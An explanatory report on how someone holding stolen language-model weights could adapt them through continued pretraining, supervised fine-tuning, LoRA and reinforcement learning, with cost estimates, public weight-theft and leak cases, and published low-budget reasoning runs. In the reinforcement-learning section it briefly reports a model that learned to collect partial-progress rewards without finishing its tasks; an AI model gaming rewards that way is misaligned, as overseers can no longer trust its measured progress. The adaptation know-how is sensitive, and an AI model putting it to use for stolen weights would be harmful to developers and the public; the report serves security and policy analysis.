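# Adapting stolen model weights through fine-tuning and low-cost post-training

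## What does a thief hold, and what can post-training change?

A large language model is a program that predicts text one fragment, or token, at a time. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training, which together with the architecture (the fixed plan of calculations) make up the trained model. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, puts their number in the billions, and the largest models have a trillion or more. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and train it further without its developer. Companies routinely do this with open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for download, and a thief could do it with a model that its developer meant to keep private.

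How much a thief would gain from post-training depends mostly on what the developer had already done to the stolen copy, and then on what the thief wants from it and can pay for. Nobody has publicly documented an adapted copy of a stolen frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), so the evidence comes from legitimate work on open-weight models, which resemble a stolen model only in some ways.

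### What the file contains

Running a model's weights requires code that performs the calculations in the right order and a tokenizer, the table that turns text into tokens and back. The dimensions of the stored matrices reveal much of the architecture, and a competent engineer could probably rebuild the rest. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that the code for published models usually comes with the weights or is easy to write. A thief may have to do without it. OpenAI told Reuters that its main code repository does not contain its model weights, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. A break-in could therefore yield either the code or the weights without the other, though news reports sometimes treat them as one thing.

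Weights are still a target because they contain the results of the computing power, data collection and algorithmic work that a developer paid for. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, make this point in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and count 38 distinct ways an attacker might get at the weights.

The file does not contain the training data, the tasks on which the developer trained the model, the programs that scored its attempts, or any record of which experiments failed. A thief can run the model without these, but has to find substitutes to improve it, which is a large part of the difficulty of adapting a stolen model.

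### The stages of training

Developers make a model in stages, starting with pretraining. A program feeds the model an enormous body of text, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. Chan and colleagues called the expense of this stage prohibitive for most people. Pretraining produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because questions often come in lists.

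Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to reproduce example answers. SFT on requests paired with good replies is called instruction tuning, and it turns a base model into an assistant. The examples may also include reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times without example answers, a verifier (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Developers usually run several rounds of both. The result is a finished model, one that its developer has post-trained and would deploy.

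During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points, and it matters a great deal which checkpoint a thief has.

A thief who steals a base checkpoint still has nearly all the post-training to do, including the instruction tuning needed to make the model much use to an ordinary person and the training in reasoning and coding. The headroom, meaning how much further post-training can improve the model on a task, is largest here. A checkpoint saved after instruction tuning but before the main rounds of RL already answers requests sensibly, but the thief still has to do most of the RL. The developer of a finished model has already done all of this, very likely with better data and far more computing power than the thief can get. The remaining headroom is in whatever the developer neglected or chose not to train, and every further step carries some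 risk of a regression, meaning that an ability gets worse.

Papers on low-cost post-training often report how much a base model improved, but that gain is little indication of how much the same training would improve a finished model. Suppose a base model solves 20 out of 100 mathematics problems and its developer's finished version solves 80. An outsider who post-trains the base model until it solves 70 has made a large gain, but still has a worse model than the developer already had. A thief holding the finished version would have had no reason to do that work.

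Which checkpoint a thief gets probably depends on where the break-in happens. A deployed model has to be on every machine that answers users, while a base checkpoint need only be in the developer's research storage, so there are more places to steal the deployed model from. The deployed copy may also be quantized, meaning the developer has rounded its numbers to lower precision to save memory, which makes it less convenient to train further than the original.

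### What an adapter may want

One possible aim is to teach the model the facts, vocabulary and procedures of a field that its original training covered thinly. The usual methods are continued pretraining (more next-token training on a large body of text from the field) and SFT on worked examples. Whether the thief has a base model or a finished one matters least for this aim, since a finished model can lack the same facts as its base. Chan and colleagues gave the benign example of adapting models to minority languages, which no central developer would have the capacity to do for hundreds of languages. Developers leave gaps like this because filling them is not profitable.

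An adapter who wants better reasoning or coding can expect large gains from RL or reasoning traces when starting from a base model. The gains from a finished model are likely to be smaller, because every leading developer already trains hard for these skills.

Instruction tuning makes a model usable as an assistant by training it to answer requests in the expected form. A stolen base model still needs this training, but a finished model has already had it, so more instruction tuning adds nothing unless the thief wants a different style or language.

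The last two aims are easy to confuse. In 2023 researchers disagreed over whether instruction tuning on a stronger model's outputs improved a small model or only made its answers look better, and Chan and colleagues recorded both positions without settling the matter. A model that has learned to sound like an assistant can impress a casual user while solving no more problems than before, so test scores are better evidence of improvement than a user's impression.

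### What the money buys

Training costs are easiest to compare in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. Rental prices vary with the chip and the market, so a flat $2 an hour is a convenient convention. At $4 an hour, the same budget buys half as many hours.

| Budget | Cost of training compute | GPU-hours at $2 an hour | What that could look like |
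|---|---|---|---|
| Small | under $10,000 | under 5,000 | eight GPUs for up to 26 days |
| Medium | $10,000 to $1 million | 5,000 to 500,000 | at the top, 1,000 GPUs for about three weeks |
| Large | above $1 million | above 500,000 | at $5 million, 2,000 GPUs for about seven weeks |

The bands cover only computing power. They exclude salaries, the cost of collecting data or building tasks, and failed trial runs, which are a large omission in practice. They also don't account for the many GPUs a very large model needs at once just to fit in memory, however short the run.

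A criminal need not pay these prices. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, relays findings by Google's security teams on intruders who hijack companies' cloud access to language models. The fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Those charges were for using models, and training them needs a different kind of access, but they show that thieves can spend sums across the whole medium band using other people's money.

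### What the public record shows about weight theft

At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for an account of their defences. Alper, reporting for Reuters, wrote that only a few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of the story). Khanna warned in the letters that a theft by China could erase the American lead with one click, but this warning is not evidence that such a theft has happened.

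The short list offers little reassurance, because a company that lost its weights would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a company with poor monitoring might not notice. Nine letters that the Office of Senator Banks (2026) made public in April asked AI companies whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had a policy of telling the government when they detect a security threat.

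Most of the known cases concern something other than weights. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, though the company says the intruder reached only chat channels open to all staff. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI documents on behalf of China. In July researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI employees' accounts and used them to reach the main code repository. Reuters reported these three cases in an article in The Indian Express. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October with hiding the device in an executive conference room, and that OpenAI said it had no indication he had taken weights, source code or customer data.

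Distillation, in which one developer trains its own model on the outputs of another's, gets far more official attention than weight theft. American security agencies have accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A distiller never gets the weights and must already have a model good enough to learn from the outputs, whereas a weight thief starts with the original model.

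Model weights have leaked before, though through people with authorised access. In March 2023 someone publicly posted the weights of LLaMA, which Meta was sharing with approved researchers. In January 2024 a quantized version of an older model by the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither model was the strongest available at the time.

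The newest and clearest case is Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models and trains custom versions for its customers. It suffered two intrusions in October 2026, the first by a financially motivated criminal group. In the second, the attackers came in through an outside cloud provider, reached the company's development machines and ran an unauthorised workload on them. Greig lists datasets and other AI-related data among what they obtained. Inc. Russia, summarising the company's statement of 9 November, explicitly names model weights, as does Seyfferth (2026) in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*. The first intrusion had also exposed partially built models in some cases, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

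Inc. Russia does not name the models. The company builds on open models, so the thieves probably took customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download. If so, the value of what they stole came from post-training, which is the reverse of the case that worries Khanna.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Chan and colleagues set out the concern about cheap adaptation in December 2023, with published models in mind. They argued that fine-tuning adds capabilities without the cost of pretraining, and that it was getting cheaper. LoRA, which freezes the weights and trains small added matrices, had cut the number of parameters to train by a factor of ten thousand on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Combining LoRA with quantization cut the memory needed 15-fold. They argued that if malicious groups' motives stay the same and the cost of acting on them falls, more groups will find it worthwhile.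 They acknowledged that cheaper fine-tuning also helps defenders, and that the balance between attack and defense was very uncertain. They also conceded that the models of 2023 did not seem helpful for their main example, a chemical attack, so their argument concerned the next generation of models.

CBS News reported that by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was banning accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, so whether models are useful to people seeking such weapons is now a question about the present. The 2023 list of cost reductions omits RL against automatic verifiers, which has since become a principal way to improve reasoning. Adapting models has also become an industry. Fireworks (2026) announced in July that its annual recurring revenue had reached $1 billion, with customers such as Uber and Shopify training and running custom models on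 its service. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and named customization as one of the reasons.

All this activity makes open-weight models the best available stand-in for stolen ones. Someone who downloads a model can do anything to its weights that a thief could, because both have the same kind of file and the same training methods work on it.

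A thief would mostly be at a disadvantage compared with someone adapting a published model. A published model comes with documentation, tested training code and a community of users who have already found the bugs. Its licence usually permits adaptation, so a company can hand the job to a hosted service. A thief could hardly upload a stolen frontier model to such a service without being asked where it came from, and would have to assemble the machines and software privately. Published results also come disproportionately from successful runs, since few people write up failures. However, small academic groups did many of the cheapest published runs, and a state laboratory with a stolen model would bring more skill and better data.

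Published models are also usually smaller than the best closed ones, so the price of adapting one with a few billion parameters will be far too low an estimate for one with a trillion. It is harder to say whether the larger model would improve less. A stronger model may learn more from each example, but its developer has probably already made more of the possible improvements.

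## How do fine-tuning and post-training methods work?

Every way of adapting a model repeats one step many times. A program runs the model on some text, calculates small changes to the weights that would make certain tokens more likely, and applies them. The engineer controls the size of the changes with a number called the learning rate. The methods differ in where the text comes from, what determines which tokens to make more likely, and how many numbers the program may change.

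### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains a model on a large amount of text from one field. This data is the easiest to gather because it doesn't need questions, answers or scores. Training normally updates every weight. The model can learn facts and terms this way, but it doesn't practice answering requests, and the procedure doesn't distinguish correct passages from wrong ones.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports unusually detailed measurements, though on small models that are now old. DeepSeek trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens of mathematical text, and the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, rose from 2.9% to 20.5%. Those 150 billion tokens are about a hundredth of the 15.6 trillion that *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) gives for the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with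 8 billion parameters. The kind of text matters too. When DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 40 billion tokens of scientific papers, the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell slightly, from 12.5% to 11.5% with one collection of papers and 11.1% with another.

Training a model in one field can also erase its skill in another. After 400 billion tokens of code, the small model solved 25.0% of HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. DeepSeek then trained it on the 150 billion tokens of mathematics, and its score fell to 12.2%, the same as before the code training. Training on the code and mathematics together preserved the coding skill, at 29.3%, but helped less with the word problems. Someone who did this to a finished model would probably also have to repeat some of its instruction tuning, since long training on raw text makes a model more likely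 to continue documents instead of following instructions.

A frontier model starts far above 2.9% in mathematics, so these gains are more relevant to a field that its developer neglected.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT needs pairs, each with a request x and a good answer y. Training tries to lower a number, the loss, which Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, define in the standard way:

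L(θ) = E[ −log p(y | x) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after request x, and E is the average over all the pairs. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the loss is a sum with one term per token. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The product is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. If training raises the middle probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.43. In full fine-tuning, the program adjusts every weight to reduce the loss.

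Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach a model a format, a style, a procedure or a particular kind of task. It can also teach facts, but only those in the examples, and a few thousand examples don't contain many. The loss measures only how closely the model's output matches the example answers, so the model learns their mistakes as readily as their correct parts. SFT also requires a person or another model that can produce good answers.

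O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) automated that last part in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. A model drafted each answer, an evaluator graded it and explained what was wrong, and the model revised the draft until it passed. The team then trained nine base models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 such examples from each of four tasks. The tasks came from customers of their employer, Baseten, which fine-tunes models for businesses. Of 1,008 planned runs, 970 reached a lower loss on held-out examples than the original model, and the other 38 all used the highest learning rate tested.

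Increasing the number of training examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the loss in every experiment where the team tried it. Repeating the same examples helped only briefly. After about two passes through the data, the loss on held-out examples began to rise, scores on the customers' own tests stopped improving, and the models got worse at following general instructions.

Loss is an imperfect measure of model quality. When O'Neill and colleagues varied only the training settings for a given model and task, runs with a lower loss generally did better on the customers' tests. This pattern did not hold between model families. At similar sizes, Llama models had a lower loss than Alibaba's Qwen models on some tasks but scored worse.

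### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning uses the same loss with a broad mixture of requests and replies. It adds little knowledge and can work with very little data. In the best-known demonstration, LIMA (2023), researchers at Meta and several universities trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They argued that the base model had already learned nearly everything it needed in pretraining, and that the examples mainly showed it which behaviour to produce. Their evidence came largely from asking people which of two answers they preferred, which is a weak test of problem-solving.

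In loosely comparable 2026 runs by O'Neill and colleagues, 5,000 examples were enough to improve models across a wide range of sizes. Each run taught one narrow task, which is easier than teaching general helpfulness, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing. Both suggest that a thief with a base checkpoint could turn it into a usable assistant with little data.

### Learning from a teacher's reasoning

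SFT can also teach a model to reason at length. The adapter collects problems, has a stronger model write out full solutions, usually discards those with wrong final answers, and trains on the rest. The loss is the same as above, but y now includes the whole reasoning trace, which may be thousands of tokens long. The student learns to write intermediate steps, check them, and abandon approaches that fail.

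Xu and colleagues at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo used this method for the first half of training VibeThinker, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They chose checkpoints by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, whereas developers commonly use pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. They picked the best checkpoint for each of four branches of mathematics and averaged the weights of the four. They reasoned that RL, the second half of the training, can only strengthen correct solutions that the model already sometimes produces, so a model with a wide range of solutions is a better starting point than one that is slightly more accurate.

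VibeThinker remained well behind large models in general knowledge, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Traces on mathematics and code teach a model how to work through problems but contain little information about other subjects.

The difficulty for a thief is finding a suitable teacher model. A stolen base checkpoint could learn from any strong open-weight model. A finished frontier model may have no stronger model to learn from, and developers of closed models often show users only summaries of their models' reasoning. The thief could still train the stolen model on its own best attempts, but that is close to reinforcement learning.

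### LoRA

LoRA limits which numbers training can change, which saves a great deal of memory, and it works with SFT and RL alike.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the program can add the two. Training adjusts only the numbers in B and A. Most software also multiplies BA by a constant, often 32 divided by r.

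A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, the adapter matrices B and A have 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the original. Their product, BA, can change W in at most 16 independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning could use all 4,096. B starts out as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the person adapting the model can add BA into W permanently or keep B and A in a small separate file.

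LoRA reduces memory use more than computation. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab calculated in *LoRA Without Regret* that a LoRA training pass takes slightly more than two-thirds as many operations as a full fine-tuning pass, because the model still has to run on the text.

That article, from September 2025, is the usual reference on whether LoRA gives up any quality, a question on which earlier papers had disagreed. Thinking Machines Lab varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each setting. In SFT on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction following and reasoning, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning under two conditions. First, it must cover all the model's layers, especially those that hold most of the parameters. Many people had applied it only to the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and this version did clearly worse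 even with the same number of trainable parameters. Second, LoRA must have enough trainable parameters to store the information in the dataset. When the dataset exceeds that capacity, LoRA keeps learning, but more slowly, so full fine-tuning is better for very large datasets, most obviously in continued pretraining. Large batches, meaning many examples per update, could also make LoRA do worse than full fine-tuning, whatever its rank.

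Later tests mostly agree, but they show a small advantage for full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues found it at least as good as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, though LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Raising LoRA's rank helped up to about 64 and hardly at all beyond that. The gap between the two methods also narrowed as the models grew.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models use only a few of their separate blocks of parameters, called experts, for each token. Many of the largest models have this design, so tests of LoRA on MoE models are more relevant to a stolen frontier model than tests on ordinary models. On a 30-billion-parameter MoE model, LoRA kept 97% to 100% of the gain from full fine-tuning. On a 235-billion-parameter one, it came close to full fine-tuning with settings carried over from much smaller models. A LoRA covering every expert is fairly big,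 which is a drawback. At rank 64, it amounted to 8.4% of the parameters of the 30-billion-parameter model, compared with about 3% for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model.

The learning rate explains some of the older disagreement, because LoRA needs a much higher one than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab put the ratio at about 10, and O'Neill and colleagues at about 33. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on a small task, classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. The first comparison, with 15 runs of each method, was inconclusive. After both learning rates were tuned, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which made them equivalent within one percentage point. Someone adapting a model without this tuning could easily conclude that LoRA is worse than it is. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce the Thinking Machines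 results with freely available training software.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the structure of a model's weights in very different ways, even when the resulting models score equally on the task they were trained for. Equal scores on that task therefore don't guarantee that the models will match on everything else.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

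RL with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. It doesn't need worked solutions, but good tasks and reliable checkers are hard to obtain. The checker scores each attempt, or rollout, 1 for success or 0 for failure, and training can update either all the weights or only a LoRA.

The common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt should do. GRPO does without it by comparing each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same task, which together form a group. If attempt i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

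Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation, std, run over the rewards in the group. Every token in an attempt gets the attempt's advantage, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. GRPO also includes a clipping rule, which keeps any one update from moving the model too far.

Suppose a model tries a problem four times and only the first attempt is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The first reward is 0.75 above the mean and the others are 0.25 below it. The average of the squared differences is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which gives +1.5 and −0.5, so the effect differs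 only in scale.

| Correct attempts out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

When all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, so the software adds a tiny number to the denominator to make the result zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general version. With k correct attempts in a group of G, the update is proportional to the standard deviation, √(k(G − k)) / G, so the model learns most from problems it gets right half the time.

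A task is useful for training only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group get the same result, and so give no signal, is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight attempts, that is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success, and DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question in 2024. But each attempt takes computing time, and no group size helps if the model never solves the problem.

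Developers therefore filter their tasks. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) filter problems the same way for their own, cheaper method in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*.

RL alone doesn't work when tasks are too hard for the model. The model in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) rarely solved its tasks in four attempts, so its developers first trained it with SFT until RL could work. They also gave partial credit, rewarding the fraction of the checker's criteria that an attempt met. They had earlier rewarded progress partway through a task, but stopped after the model learned to collect those rewards without finishing the task.

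For someone with a finished model, the likelier problem is tasks that are too easy, because the model already solves most public training problems every time. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a way to make existing programming problems harder automatically, and tests it by training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b with RL on either the original problems or a mixture of originals and harder versions. On a set of hard coding problems outside the training data, training on the mixture raised pass@1 by 8.7 points, compared with about 5 for the originals alone. The same approach might work on a stolen model, but the thief would need to keep producing new tasks as the model improved.

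Reinforcement learning (RL) can't teach a model a fact that never appears in its attempts, because the verifier only scores each attempt 1 or 0. It can make a model much more reliable at tasks it sometimes gets right, but researchers still dispute whether it adds abilities beyond that.

### LoRA in reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines Lab explains LoRA's strong performance in RL by how little information the training signal contains. A verifier's right-or-wrong result provides at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. One of the company's experiments used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, for a total of at most 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, which is ample capacity for that much information. In the company's mathematics tests, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning.

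Akgül and colleagues also found that RL made only a small change to the models they studied. They used a rank-32 LoRA to make four small base models imitate versions that other teams had trained with RL. With only 100 problems and less than 0.5% of the parameters, the imitations matched the RL-trained versions on two mathematics tests. Imitating a trained model is much easier than producing one, so the result does not provide a way to surpass the RL-trained versions with little compute.

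Two other sources report that LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a result in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with RL from human preferences. In *SRPO* (2026), which presents a method that has the model reflect on its own attempts, LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition.

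The main warning comes from Kazakov and Javat, who trained Qwen 3 8B, starting from its base version, on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems. Ranks 1 to 32 scored between 76% and 79%, about the same as full fine-tuning at 77.3%. Rank 64 scored 73.1%, and rank 128 collapsed to 4.7%. With larger batches, rank 64 collapsed too. Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model, but it tuned the learning rate for each setting. Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate and a single pass through the data throughout. The collapse therefore probably comes from the training recipe, which is roughly Kazakov and Javat's own interpretation.

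Tuning is less likely to explain two more of Kazakov and Javat's results. On logic puzzles, a rank-8 LoRA scored 11.8% and full fine-tuning scored 19.1%, so LoRA's success in mathematics may not carry over to every kind of reasoning, though each score comes from a single run. The base models Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B stayed below 4% on the hard mathematics problems with every form of LoRA that Kazakov and Javat tried. They suggest that the models had too little pretraining for the method to work, with about 15 trillion tokens compared with Qwen's 36 trillion. A simpler possible explanation is that the models almost never solved a problem, so nearly every group of attempts scored all zeros.

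Most of these RL comparisons used models of about 8 billion parameters, and Kazakov and Javat leave open whether the same collapse would occur in much larger models or mixture-of-experts models. A thief with a frontier model would have to find workable settings by trial and error, and would pay for a run on the full-size model each time one failed.

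## What have low-budget runs achieved in mathematical reasoning?

Outsiders have tried these methods on mathematics more than on anything else, because a program can check a final answer. Most report scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Each year has two exams of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number. A model's score is the percentage of those 30 problems it solves, usually averaged over many attempts, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

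The first cheap runs to attract wide attention came in January and February 2025. All started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a finished Alibaba model, and used SFT on a teacher model's reasoning traces. Sky-T1, from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used about 17,000 examples and cost under $450. s1 used 1,000 examples with traces from a Google model and trained for 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. LIMO used 817 examples. Small gaps between published scores mean little, because the same starting model scored 16.7% in Sky-T1's tests and 26.7% in s1's, a difference of three problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also had a lot of room to improve because Alibaba had not trained it to reason at length, which is true of few finished models today.

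Larger developers have also reported the resources they used for reasoning training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) does so for DeepSeek's own model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its data and code along with the weights. Xu and colleagues compare the costs of their model, VibeThinker, with those of DeepScaleR, a small model from Berkeley, and MiniMax-M1, a large one from the Chinese developer MiniMax.

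| Date | Run | Starting model | Method | Stated cost | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on traces | under $450 | AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| Jan 2025 | s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on traces | 7 GPU-hours, about $14 at $2 an hour | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 56.7 |
| Feb 2025 | LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on traces | no dollar figure | AIME 2024 | about 17 | 57.1 |
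| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 base, 671 billion parameters | RL and SFT | $294,000 | AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Feb 2025 | DeepScaleR | 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on R1's traces | RL | $4,500 | AIME 2025 | 22.7 | 31.5 |
| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax's own model, 456 billion parameters | RL | $535,000 | AIME 2025 | not given | 74.6 |
| Nov 2025 | VibeThinker | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B base | SFT, then RL | $7,800 | AIME 2025 | 4.3 | 74.4 |
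| Dec 2025 | Olmo 3.1 Think | Olmo 3 base, 32 billion parameters | SFT, preference training, RL | no dollar figure for post-training | AIME 2025 | not given | 78.1 |

The cheap runs of 2026 are harder to compare with these. Kazakov and Javat scored their LoRA runs on their own set of hard problems and did not report the cost. The same year, Akgül and colleagues proposed ReasonMaxxer, a method intended to achieve the gains of RL more cheaply.

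### How VibeThinker got from 4.3 to 74.4

VibeThinker has the largest gain in the table and one of the lowest costs. The team at Sina Weibo started from a base model that Alibaba had pretrained mostly on mathematics and released in September 2024.

In the first of two SFT stages, the team picked a checkpoint for each of four branches of mathematics, based on pass@k on test problems that a capable language model had written. In the second stage, they averaged the four checkpoints equally. The averaged model did well on both pass@1 and pass@k, so its wider range of solutions did not come with lower accuracy.

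The RL stage used GRPO with one change. If the model solves a fraction p of its attempts at a problem, the training program calculates how far p is from one half:

D = p · ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / 0.5)

It then multiplies every advantage for that problem by w = exp(−λD), where the engineer chooses the constant λ. When half the attempts succeed, D is 0 and w is 1, so nothing changes. When one attempt in eight succeeds, D is 0.316, and the advantages shrink to 73% of their original size if λ is 1 and to 21% if λ is 5. GRPO already favours problems that the model solves half the time, and this change strengthens that preference. The published scores are for the whole recipe, so they don't show how much this part added. The team trained on mathematics with a limit of 16,000 tokens, then with 32,000, and finally on code.

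| Test | Base model | VibeThinker | First DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 80.3 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| HMMT 2025, a university-run mathematics contest | 0.6 | 50.4 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5, programming problems | 0.0 | 55.9 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 16.4 | 46.7 | 71.5 |

On AIME 2025, VibeThinker beats a model more than 400 times its size by about 1.3 problems out of 30, but it is well behind in programming and further behind in science. Xu and colleagues report that it scores 20 to 40 points below the leading models on GPQA and suggest that a model this small may be unable to hold broad general knowledge. A stolen frontier base model would not have this weakness, because its weights already contain that knowledge.

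The mathematics scores could be somewhat inflated by test problems leaking into the training data. AIME 2025 took place after Alibaba released the base model, so its problems can't have been in the pretraining data. But the team did its own training later in 2025, mostly on data from public collections. They removed training examples that shared a run of ten words or word fragments with a test, which catches copies but could miss reworded problems. Leakage seems unlikely to explain a rise of 70 points, though it could plausibly explain a few.

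VibeThinker's result is also far from typical. Xu and colleagues note that many academic attempts to fine-tune the same base model scored well below 20 on AIME 2024, and one much-discussed method reached only 6.87. DeepScaleR, Nvidia's ProRL and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, all models of about the same size, scored between 31 and 37 on AIME 2025. Someone adapting a model with $8,000 should expect results closer to these than to VibeThinker's.

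### What the stated costs leave out

Nearly every dollar figure in the first table is GPU-hours multiplied by a rental price, and the prices differ. VibeThinker used 3,900 GPU-hours at $2 each, and DeepScaleR used 3,800 on an older chip at about $1.18 each, so the two runs were closer in size than their costs of $7,800 and $4,500 suggest. None of the figures includes salaries.

Most of these cost figures also exclude the cost of the teacher. The s1 team got its traces from a model that Google had paid to develop. DeepScaleR started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's output, so its $4,500 figure leaves out some of the $294,000 spent on R1. Xu and colleagues call their SFT method distillation and took most of their examples from public datasets, which other people had paid to produce. A thief can use such datasets too, so the omission has little effect on the estimate for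 a stolen base model. It matters far more for a finished frontier model, which may have no stronger teacher.

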